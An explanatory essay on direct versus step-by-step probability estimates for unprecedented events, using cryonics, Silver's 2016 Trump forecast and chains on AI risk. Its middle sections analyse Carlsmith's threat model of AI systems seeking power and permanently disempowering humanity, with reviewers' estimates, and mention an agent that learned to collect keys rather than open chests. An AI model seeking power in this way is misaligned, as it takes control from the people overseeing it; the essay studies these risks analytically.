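# Overall Judgement or Step-by-Step Breakdown: How to Estimate the Probability of Unlikely, Transformative Futures

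## Two ways to estimate the chance of something that has never happened

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events for which past data are scarce or of doubtful relevance. Most of its questions concern elections, wars and prices, but people also want probabilities for things that have never happened, such as an artificial intelligence taking over scientific research, a catastrophe ending civilisation, or the revival of a frozen human being. A forecaster can estimate such a probability in two ways. They can consider the event as a whole and state a probability from an overall impression, which is called a *direct estimate* or holistic judgement. Or they can split the question into parts, estimate each part and combine the answers by a stated rule, which is called a *decomposition*. Although both methods estimate the same quantity, their answers can differ by a factor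 of ten or more.

In *Cryonics Chances*, the economist Robin Hanson (2024) used both methods to poll people on whether cryonics will work. Cryonics is the freezing of people at death in the hope that a later civilisation can revive them. Hanson ran eight online polls, each on one necessary step, such as the customer dying where a team can reach the body, the team freezing it well, or the freezing saving enough information. Respondents estimated the chance of each step assuming all earlier steps had succeeded. Six of the eight median answers were 31%, 31%, 8.7%, 28%, 19% and 2.7%, which multiply to about 0.001% even without the other two. A ninth poll asked for the total chance of success, which Hanson defined as the product of the other eight chances. The median answer was about 60 times the product of the eight medians.

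The figure of 60 deserves little weight. The respondents selected themselves and did not have to answer all nine polls, and the curve Hanson fitted to their answers gave one step a median above 100%. He himself calls the results very rough. Still, the respondents could see a definition under which the two numbers were equal.

### Chains and lists of routes

Hanson's eight steps form a *chain*, a decomposition into steps that must all happen. For three steps the rule is

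P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The second and third terms are *conditional probabilities*. P(B given A) is the probability of B assuming A has happened. Hanson's answers to his eight questions were 90%, 90%, 50%, 80%, 90%, 15%, 95% and 95%, and their product is 4%. The product is low mainly because of the 50% and the 15%, which multiply to 7.5%. The other six answers together only cut that roughly in half.

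The conditions matter because the steps usually depend on one another. For example, Jeff Kaufman points out in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* that the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of the cryonics organisation are far from independent. Suppose that society has an 80% chance of holding together and the organisation a 70% chance of surviving, and that the organisation never outlives a collapse. Multiplying the two figures gives a 56% chance of both, which is too low because it counts the risk of collapse twice. The organisation survives only if society holds together, so the chance of both is 70%. Using the conditional figure gives the right answer, since the organisation's chance of surviving if society holds together is 70/80, or 87.5%, and 80% × 87.5% = 70%.

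A *list of routes* breaks an event into alternative ways it could happen, any one of which is enough. The event fails to happen only if every route fails, so if the routes are independent, its probability is 1 minus the product of the chances that each route fails. With three routes at 10%, 5% and 20%, that is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80), or about 32%. Here too the answer depends on how the parts are related. If no two routes can occur together, their probabilities add up to 35%. If the two smaller routes can occur only when the largest does, they contribute nothing and the answer is 20%.

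Molly Hickman (2024), in *How Not To Predict The Future*, describes a list of this kind that went wrong. Hickman, an analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute, wanted to estimate the chance that Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of 2022. She listed all the ways he might stop being general secretary, such as dying, retiring, changing his title or losing a power struggle. She gave each a small probability and calculated a 72% chance that none would happen. The crowd on the same forecasting platform gave him a 94% chance of staying, and he stayed. Hickman notes that she treated the routes as independent, although he could hardly both retire and be deposed. That simplification cannot explain the miss, because treating the routes as mutually exclusive would have raised the total chance of departure and made her forecast worse. The problem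 was the probabilities she gave the individual routes. Thirty-three independent routes at 1% each produce a 28% chance of departure, and few people can tell by introspection whether an unlikely event deserves 1% or 0.1%.

The two rules are equivalent, because every step that must succeed is also a possible way to fail. If a hundred independent steps each have a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 37%. Each step has a 1% chance of failure, and the chance that at least one fails is the remaining 63%.

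A question also has no single correct decomposition. When Hickman's forecasting group, Samotsvety, estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, she put her own probabilities into a six-step chain by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and got 16.1%. She then got 1.7% from a colleague's chain, whose steps were whether an AI would have the motive, the means and the opportunity to cause doom, and whether all three would come together. Her two estimates differed by a factor of nine, though she had the same knowledge when she made both.

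### What the contrast is not

Choosing between a direct estimate and a decomposition is separate from choosing between words and numbers, though the two choices are easily confused. In the 1960s Sherman Kent of the CIA asked 23 NATO analysts to translate phrases from intelligence reports into probabilities, and Hickman recounts that "probable" meant about 30% to one reader and 80% to another. That is a good reason to use numbers, but a number can also express a gut feeling. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), reported that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Readers can't tell from such a figure alone how it was reached. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, asked 334 American doctors for their views in both forms. In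 words, 47% found it somewhat or very implausible that preservation could lead to revival. In numbers, the median doctor gave a 25.5% chance that a brain preserved under ideal conditions would keep enough information. Both answers were direct estimates, and they need not conflict, because the numerical question was narrower.

Readers may also confuse the difference between these methods with the difference between causal stories and base rates. A base rate is how often events of some kind have happened before, and a forecaster can use one with either method. For a direct estimate, the forecaster can simply use the base rate. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a founder who expects to build the next Google, when there may be millions of start-ups and hardly any end up like that. In a step-by-step estimate, the forecaster can use base rates for individual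 steps. Hanson points out that cryonics organisations' records show far fewer failures at his first two steps than the 69% his respondents supposed.

An event that has never happened still has a base rate of sorts, because we can count the failures. Laplace's rule of succession, the oldest method of this kind, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next attempt succeeds after n attempts have failed. If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt at human-level AI, the 65 failures up to 2021 give a chance of about 1.5% for the following year. Karnofsky summarises a report that refined this reasoning, using almost no information about AI itself and no account of how anyone would build human-level AI. The report's best guess was an 8% chance by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%.

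Either method can be slow or quick. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and practised generalists argued for four months over the probabilities of global catastrophes, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group persuaded the other much. By contrast, Kaufman took a group of acquaintances through a 24-step breakdown of the chance that cryonics works during a bus ride home (*More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, 2012).

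The inputs of that chain were direct estimates. When a reader of Kaufman's public spreadsheet of cryonics probabilities asked where one of the figures came from, he answered, "It's a very rough guess, like most of them." Consulting experts does not always help. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists on what amounts to a single link, whether a well-preserved brain would still hold memories that someone could in theory decode. The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few of the neuroscientists held a view close to the median. A forecaster who uses decomposition still relies on judgement, but applies it to different questions.

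### Why these are the hard cases

For ordinary questions, a forecaster can try both methods, wait for the outcomes and keep whichever works better. This procedure fails with unlikely, transformative events for several reasons.

Transformative futures have no close precedents. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction through AI is too unlike anything in the past for us to estimate its probability by induction, and that no theory exists from which to deduce it. Karnofsky is more hopeful about finding starting points, but his own examples vary widely. For the claim that this century is the most important in history, he derives prior probabilities from 1 in 1,000 down to less than 1 in 10 million, depending on how many centuries one counts and which ones one considers comparable.

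These forecasts have long horizons. *What percentage of people cryopreserved between 2020 and 2050 will be revived* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, is due to close on 1 January 2200, so none of the 45 people who had answered it can expect to live to see their score. Old forecasts are not much use as a substitute for waiting. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past exercises that looked ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to be judged right or wrong.

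Forecasters therefore get little feedback, and what they get is on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the early results of the tournament that Karger and colleagues describe, in which 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero, so accurate short-range forecasters did not share a view of the long-range risks that others could follow. Skill on ordinary questions did not prevent surprises either. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Domain experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and *superforecasters*, people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, had given it 2.3%.

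An error of five percentage points hardly matters when the true chance is 50%, but when the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 6% overstates the risk sixfold. Multiplying that estimate by the number of lives at stake overstates the expected loss sixfold too. Comparing forecasts with outcomes exposes such errors very slowly. If a forecaster correctly gives 2% to each of a hundred independent events, there is still a 13% chance that none occurs, and a rival who said 0.2% for each would then look better.

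### Calibration and coherence

People judge forecasts by two standards that are easy to confuse. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them will happen. *Coherence* is whether a person's probabilities are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. Someone who gave the median answers to all nine of Hanson's polls would be incoherent, because their overall estimate would not equal the product of their estimates for the steps.

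A forecaster can be coherent without being calibrated. We can check coherence immediately, but we need outcomes to check calibration. A man in a desert who announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of none every morning is coherent, because his probabilities add up to 100%, but he isn't calibrated, because it rarely rains there. The six people on Kaufman's bus, including Kaufman, were also coherent, since each person's total was calculated by multiplication from their own 24 answers. Their totals ranged from a 65% chance of revival to about 1 in 1,500. At most one of them can be close to the truth, and we can't tell which by checking the arithmetic.

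### Five positions

Because these forecasts are unlikely to be tested decisively, people who think about them have settled into five positions. Defenders of decomposition think forecasters should break the question into steps, because small, definite questions are easier to judge and argue about than one large, vague one. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that multiplying many moderate probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely, especially when people fail to condition each stage on the ones before it. Other forecasters weigh several perspectives rather than rely on a single model, much as Hickman advises averaging a few decompositions before consulting one's gut. A fourth group makes the final judgement by intuition but wants forecasters to explain any departure from an explicit model, even one whose inputs are rough guesses. Critics such as Narayanan and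 Kapoor reject precise numbers for events this remote, whichever method produced them, as too poorly grounded to guide policy.

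## The case for breaking the question into steps

Advocates of decomposition take their method from decision analysis, the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty. Howard Raiffa, one of its founders, described its spirit in 1968 as "divide and conquer". Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, quoted Raiffa and gave three reasons why the method should beat a direct estimate. People who go through the parts can consider more factors. A computer can combine the parts better than people can in their heads. Errors in the parts should also tend to offset one another. The researchers expected the gain to be greatest where people know least, which would include events that have never happened.

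The errors cancel only partly, though. Suppose a forecaster estimates six steps, and each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If the estimates are all too high or all too low, it is wrong by a factor of about 11. Multiplying therefore helps only if the forecaster's overall estimate would have been even further off, which means the steps have to be a good deal easier to judge than the whole. For their test questions, Armstrong and colleagues chose parts that people had fairly good general information about. Few students could say how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969, but they had some idea of the population, how many people smoked and how much a smoker smokes in a day.

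The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, puts more weight on finding out where one's ignorance lies. In *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, a summary published by his company, Good Judgment, he and Dan Gardner urge forecasters to separate the knowable parts of a problem from the unknowable ones, expose their assumptions and make a best guess at the rest. Their book gives the example of Peter Backus, a single man in London who estimated how many women in the city might suit him. He started with about six million people. Half were women, half of those were single, a fifth of those were the right age and 26% of those were graduates, which leaves 78,000. Anyone could look those figures up. Backus then guessed that he would find 5% of the women attractive, that 5% of those would find him attractive, and that he would get on with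 10% of the remainder. That leaves about 20 (the book gives 26, perhaps because it rounds the inputs). The guesses shrink the pool by a factor of 4,000 and the statistics only by a factor of 77. The breakdown therefore shows that a sceptic should argue about the guesses, which would not be clear from the final number alone.

Tetlock and Gardner also advise forecasters to skip "cloud-like" questions, on which even elaborate statistical models do no better than chance. Good Judgment lists this advice first. The book's example is predicting the winner of a presidential election twelve years away. A question about AI in 2070 looks at least as cloudy, so defenders of the step-by-step method who cite Tetlock for such forecasts are applying his advice beyond its intended range. They need an argument that works even when nobody can show that the final number is accurate.

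### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, whose six-step chain Hickman used, offers such an argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He asked how likely it was that by 2070 AI systems would permanently take power from humanity and so ruin its long-term prospects. He focused on systems he called APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware). An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion, makes and carries out plans, and has a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. Each of his probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises.

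| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
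| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the first number mainly on his own forecast of AI progress, which he did not defend in the report, and he invited readers to substitute theirs. He put incentives at 80% because planning and strategic awareness should help with many tasks, though collections of specialised systems might do the same work without either. On the third premise, he expected developers to have trouble controlling the objectives of systems that they select for measurable performance. But he also expected testing to reveal many problems, and developers to have reasons not to deploy a system they were unsure of. If the third premise held anyway, people would probably be building systems that were both dangerous and tempting to deploy, so he gave the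 fourth 65%. His main reason for doubting the fourth was that smaller accidents might come first and serve as warnings. He gave the fifth only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, is still far from humanity losing control altogether. He admitted that he had not thought much about the sixth.

The two answers of 40% lower the total the most. Their product is 16%, while the product of the other four is 32%. A reader who disagrees with the total can see which answers to question first, and can also see that Carlsmith argued for some of the numbers at length and for others hardly at all.

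The table also shows how much has to happen before the catastrophe does. Carlsmith concedes that long chains have their own biases, but points out that someone who forecasts the conclusion directly, or from very few premises, may overlook how many conditions it depends on. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post where Carlsmith invited feedback, made a similar point about geopolitics. The commenter said that people tend to overestimate the chance that something happens, and to raise the probability of a war too much after an altercation. Asking how likely each further step is usually lowers the estimate. But this commenter had never used a chain of more than four steps, and warned that people can mislead themselves with a list of routes to an outcome as easily as with a chain.

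Another commenter doubted that anyone had ever gained a great insight by assigning probabilities to a six-step argument. He thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom did better by examining one simple argument from every side. Carlsmith replied that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is itself a multi-step argument. Its steps run roughly from the arrival of superintelligence, through a fast take-off and a decisive advantage for one system, to the difficulty of aligning it. Since Bostrom put no probabilities on them, readers cannot tell how likely he thought the disaster was. Carlsmith's reply seems right, because anyone who argues for a dramatic conclusion relies on several premises, which may not all hold whether or not the author writes that risk down, but it does not show that his own six premises are the right ones.

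### How far the total moves

Carlsmith tested how much the 5% depended on his inputs by using low and high estimates for the premises. The product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. Neither end requires an extreme view of any single step, since six estimates of 32% multiply to about 0.1% and six of 86% to about 40%. When he drew the inputs at random from distributions, the range narrowed a little, because random draws are rarely low on all six premises at once. He warned that this method misses some correlations, since a person who is too hopeful about one step may well be too hopeful about the next.

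His central estimate was also unstable, moving between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had most in mind. Small shifts in the premises can produce a swing of that size if they all go in the same direction. Subtracting ten percentage points from each premise's probability lowers the product to 1.6%. Adding ten to each, but only five to the last so that it stops at 100%, raises the product to 12.7%, about eight times as high.

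Carlsmith also describes the product as a lower bound, because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six premises are false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. In the forum discussion, he doubted that the scenarios he had left out made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up exactly half, the total would be about 10%. Despite the term "lower bound", the true risk could easily be below 5% if the six inputs are too high.

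In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to above 10%. In the explanation Hickman quotes, he started from the first premise, where he had given APS systems a 65% chance of arriving by 2070. A total of 5% therefore implied about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe if they did arrive. On reflection he did not expect to feel so confident when faced with a machine that surpassed humans at science, strategy and persuasion. Defenders of decomposition can count this in their favour, because Carlsmith could easily separate the danger from the timing once each had its own number. But he found the error by judging directly how safe he would feel, and he trusted that judgement over the product of the remaining five steps.

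### What an unstable total can still do

Carlsmith says readers should hold his numbers very lightly. He offers them because he thinks they communicate his best guess better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers of the draft for numbers for similar reasons. In its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it said it preferred even rough probabilities to words such as "plausible" and "unlikely".

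The reviewers' answers test both claims. As a statement of a best guess, the total can show only large differences of opinion. The philosopher Christian Tarsney estimated 3.5% and the AI researcher Neel Nanda 9%. Both figures fall within the range that Carlsmith's estimate covered as his mood changed, so the totals alone give no reason to think that the three men disagreed. The researcher Ben Garfinkel's 0.4% and the forecaster Eli Lifland's 30% indicate real disagreement. Even this coarse distinction is more informative than words, since all five might have called the risk "significant".

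The individual steps are more informative than the totals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, put the risk at 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's figure. He gave the same answers as Carlsmith on incentives, the difficulty of alignment and the chance of trillion-dollar damage. The whole gap comes from the other three premises, where he gave 25% rather than 65% to APS systems arriving in time, 20% rather than 40% to humanity losing power, and 50% rather than 95% to that being a catastrophe. He thought the values of the systems in charge would probably be only slightly wrong, and might even be better than ours. Had the two compared only their totals, they might have debated the difficulty of alignment, on which they agreed. Garfinkel's total was close to Aschenbrenner's, but the two disagreed on the difficulty of alignment, to which Garfinkel gave only 15%.

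Carlsmith used the chain this way himself. A critic on the forum objected that a 5% risk estimate was far too confident, since it meant being 95% sure that no such catastrophe would happen. Carlsmith asked him which premises he would give different probabilities, which scenarios outside the premises worried him, and how likely he thought those were. Objections to a single premise are easier to answer than objections to the total, because people can discuss the reasons for that premise's probability.

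Forecasters can also apply new evidence to a single step. If new experiments persuaded Carlsmith to raise the third premise from 40% to 60%, the product would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%, and he would not have to reconsider the other premises. This works only when the evidence bears on just one step. An early accident with a power-seeking system might make the third premise more likely, but it might also make the fifth less likely if it frightened governments into acting.

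The philosopher David Thorstad, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, for a total of 0.00002%, more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Those two premises account for a factor of 32,000 in that difference. Five years after the report, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) still set out the argument in Carlsmith's six premises and concentrated on the third and fourth. People usually defend both by arguing that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it, and may pursue it without going so far as to disempower humanity. He writes that he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

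Breaking the question into steps makes it clearer which step each piece of evidence bears on. Those who worry about alignment cite an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, but that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad answers that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand far better what people want. When he told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. What a model says in a conversation is weak evidence of what it would do with real power. Still, both sides can see that this evidence bears on how hard alignment is, not on whether anyone can build such systems by 2070.

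Neither side has persuaded the other, and they may be discussing slightly different claims. Thorstad treats the premises as unconditional, whereas Carlsmith assumes at each step that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith also says that he did not word the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, and that people who disagree about one may be interpreting it differently. That seems to have happened in at least one review. An anonymous computer scientist, who may have misread the last premise, gave it a probability far below 0.1%, while most reviewers gave it 70% or more.

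The method helps least when a single disagreement affects several steps at once. Lifland's total was nearly six times Carlsmith's, yet no single premise contributed more than a factor of two. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure much too low. They differed in large part because Soares expected civilisation to respond incompetently, which would make safe design less likely and make people less likely to heed warnings or recover after an accident. Soares merged the later premises instead of answering them one by one, and put the risk above 77%. Hickman observes that forecasters may agree on the components and still disagree about how to combine them. To make progress with Soares, Carlsmith would have to argue about how well institutions respond to danger, which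 none of his six premises directly covers.

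## The objection that multiplying stages makes anything look unlikely

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to long chains of probabilities, whatever they predict. In what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, a person splits an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them until the event looks improbable. Yudkowsky has a stake in the question, since he thinks advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone and chains like Carlsmith's give far lower probabilities, but his main example comes from American politics.

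### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online entry built around Yudkowsky's argument, recounts the forecast. Silver named six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him at most a 50% chance at each: the free-for-all among many candidates, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. Six chances of 50% multiply to 1.6%, close to Silver's estimate.

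By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures put his chance of passing the remaining two at 50% × 50%, or 25%. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put it at 75%, and he went on to win the nomination.

Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's victory alone does not show that Silver forecast badly, and Arbital allows that a low figure in August may have been reasonable. The 25% is harder to defend. If 50% had been right for every stage, Trump would have had only a 6% chance of getting through the first four, so his success in those stages was good reason to doubt the 50%.

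Silver raised his estimate as the race went on, from about 5% in September 2015 (New America's *Democracy's Revenge*) to 12 or 13% in early January (Fortune, 2016). Nobody had voted by then, so Trump had passed two stages at most, and four more at 50% each would have left him with about 6%. Silver's estimate was therefore about twice what his chain implied, but still far too low. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, written by a rival forecaster, describes Trump's nomination as near-inevitable by early February and blames Silver's site for committing to the six stages. Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*).

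### Why the product comes out too low

Yudkowsky's first explanation is that forecasters judge later stages by what they believe today. Silver knew that each probability should assume success at the earlier stages. But he was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 collecting delegates, rather than one who had already beaten most of the field. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who try to assume earlier success adjust their estimates too little, because imagining a success changes their minds less than seeing one.

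An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an event must pass five stages. There is a 30% chance that the world is favourable, in which case each stage succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise each stage succeeds 30% of the time. Taken alone, each stage has a 48% chance of success (30% × 90% + 70% × 30%), and multiplying the five chances together gives 2.5%. The true chance of passing all five is about 18%, seven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the favourable world.

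The forecaster who answered 2.5% ignored the evidence that each success provides. A success is three times as likely in the favourable world as in the unfavourable one, so each success triples the odds that the world is favourable. The odds start at 3 to 7 and reach 243 to 7 after four successes.

| Stage | Chance that the world is favourable, given the successes so far | Chance of passing this stage |
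|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 48% |
| 2 | 56% | 64% |
| 3 | 79% | 78% |
| 4 | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 97% | 88% |

The figures in the last column multiply to the correct 18%. A forecaster who understands all this but moves only halfway from 48% to the right answer at each stage still gets less than 8%, which is too low by more than a factor of two. Saying that one has conditioned on the earlier stages is therefore a weak defence, because the adjustments may be in the right direction but too small.

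In the extreme case, the first stage determines all the others. If the jelly beans in a jar are all red, all green or all blue, and each colour is equally likely, the chance of drawing a hundred blue beans in a row is one in three, even though one third multiplied by itself a hundred times is practically zero.

Yudkowsky also complains that forecasters overlook other routes to an outcome and treat stages as necessary when they are not. Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to pass the sixth. But removing that stage only doubles the product, to about 3%, and Yudkowsky did not think this mistake had affected Silver's forecast much.

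Another of his explanations is that people avoid extreme probabilities. A forecaster who never goes above 80% cannot give more than 11% to any event with ten stages, even one that is nearly certain. To give such an event a 90% chance, they would have to average about 99% per stage. Warnings against overconfidence make such high estimates harder to give. In March 2016 the markets' 75% corresponded to something like an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get past the convention. Someone who has read that events given 90% often happen less than 90% of the time might well have lowered both numbers.

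A sceptic who wants a low answer can add stages. Splitting a stage doesn't change the answer if the forecaster raises the probabilities to match, since two stages at 80% multiply to about 64%. But the answer falls if people keep giving each stage 70% or 80% no matter how many stages there are. Yudkowsky calls the approach "a doomed methodology" and advises avoiding it altogether.

### Kaufman's defence

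Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's cryonics chain, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had made every probability conditional on all the earlier steps going right, and had said so in a footnote that he suspected Yudkowsky had missed. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that running him as a computer simulation would cost too much, because a civilisation that had got through the earlier steps would probably have very cheap and powerful computers.

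Kaufman also looked for other routes, such as future doctors reviving the body itself instead of scanning the brain, but he put that below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect tissue during freezing are so toxic. He was not a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his estimate had reached a threshold he chose in advance.

He did concede that it is very hard to absorb an imagined success as fully as a real one, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also admitted that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that they implied a 75% chance of failure. He had fixed this by the second version, but the mistake must be easy to make if a careful person who hoped for a high answer made it.

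Kaufman's best point is that Yudkowsky condemned a whole method based on two examples, one of which nobody can score yet. As an example of the method working, Kaufman cited businesses that predict what share of potential customers will buy something by estimating the share who get through each step and multiplying. He says this works much better than guessing the final figure. The example supports the arithmetic more than forecasts of unprecedented events, because a business can get its conditional probabilities by counting how many of the people who reached the third step went on to the fourth, while Silver and Kaufman had to guess theirs. Kaufman asked readers for more cases, successful or not. Seven years later he had heard of only a few more people using the method, and he still thought it was too early to call the method a fallacy.

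Other defenders point out that the multiplication rule is a theorem. One forum commenter joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the rule is false. If the answer is wrong, either some of the probabilities are wrong or the chain has left out a route to the outcome. The commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that people often fail to imagine themselves in a world where the earlier stages have happened, but thought readers had remembered the fallacy's name and forgotten the mistakes it refers to.

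Conditioning properly can also lower a probability. The same commenter noted that if a team of AI developers has fixed three problems, each only after it had caused trouble, we should think the team less likely to prevent a fourth. A chain is biased downwards only if the forecaster has underestimated how much success at one stage raises the probability of success at the next.

### Shared assumptions

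A forum post from 2023 argues that forecasters nearly always make this mistake. Its author was 75% confident that his claims were largely correct. He thinks other routes to a takeover matter less than critics suppose, at least in Carlsmith's chain, because most ways for AI to take over involve most of the premises. He sees a bigger problem, which is that the same habits of thought influence a person's answers at several stages. Someone who expects abrupt changes in many areas of life will tend to think both that AI will be hard to align and that a misaligned AI could suddenly take control. If alignment does turn out to be hard, that supports this person's outlook and should raise the estimated chance of a takeover. But a forecaster with a different outlook can easily accept that alignment is hard for the sake of argument without revising that outlook.

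Forecasters also tend to make these estimates because somebody disagrees with them. If the early stages go as the other person predicted, that is evidence for that person's whole worldview, including parts the forecaster has never understood. The post compares this to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday, the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even without knowing why the first three trades failed.

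The author checked his idea against the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers and found that people who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to others. He warned readers to put almost no trust in this result. The pattern does not show that any individual reviewer conditioned badly, since a pessimist may have good reasons to be pessimistic throughout. It matters more to a reader who wants to combine the reviewers' views. Suppose one reviewer gives 90% to each of five stages, another gives 30%, and the reader trusts them equally. Averaging their answers at each stage gives 60%, and multiplying the five averages gives 8%. Multiplying each reviewer's answers first gives totals of 59% and 0.2%, which average to 30%. The second method is right if the reader thinks one of the two reviewers is correct but can't tell which.

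The post's author had often seen people claim that chains give answers that are too low in practice, but he had not found good evidence for it. One commenter tried to strengthen the argument with numbers, suggesting that a skilled forecaster might have a 90% chance of not underestimating the first of six stages, 80% for the second, and so on down to 50% for the last. That leaves only an 8% chance of not underestimating any stage. This calculation multiplies six moderate probabilities to make a good forecast look unlikely, so anyone who accepts the objection should distrust the calculation.

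### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Critics most often accuse *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) of this fallacy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI as broadly capable as a person. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a stricter standard, which they called transformative AGI. To meet it, AI systems would have to be doing nearly all valuable human work by 2043, including physical work, for no more than about $25 an hour. Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting competitions, and Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest, whose judges gave AGI by 2043 a 10% to 45% chance.

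| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms. | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans. | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person. | 16% | 3.8% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers. | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively expand the production of chips and power. | 46% | 1.1% |
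| Regulation does not derail progress. | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising one. | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress. | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress. | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress. | 95% | 0.4% |

The lowest figure also has the most detailed calculation behind it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second. A system that needed as much would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour to run on the best chips of 2023, so costs had to fall by a factor of about 100,000. They expected the price of computing to fall by a factor of 10 to 100, and estimated how likely it was that an AGI would need little enough computing to make up the rest. They spread their probability evenly over ten bands of computing needs, from less than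 a hundred-thousandth of what a brain uses to more than 100,000 times as much. Combined with their forecast for chips, this gave a 16% chance that costs would fall far enough, almost all of it from cases where an AGI needs less than a thousandth of the computing a brain does.

They knew about the fallacy and admitted that any framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Their result was also much lower than their own intuition, and they wrote that they had been wrong until recently. They defended it by denying that they had made either of two mistakes that would make a chain unfair. First, they argued that they had not ignored other routes, because their steps were general enough to cover many kinds of algorithm and many timetables. Second, they said they had not used unconditional probabilities. They assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories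 and power plants far faster than today's, and without that assumption their 46% estimate would have been much lower. They also expected such a world to face more risk of war and regulation, because governments would feel threatened, and this lowered some of the later figures.

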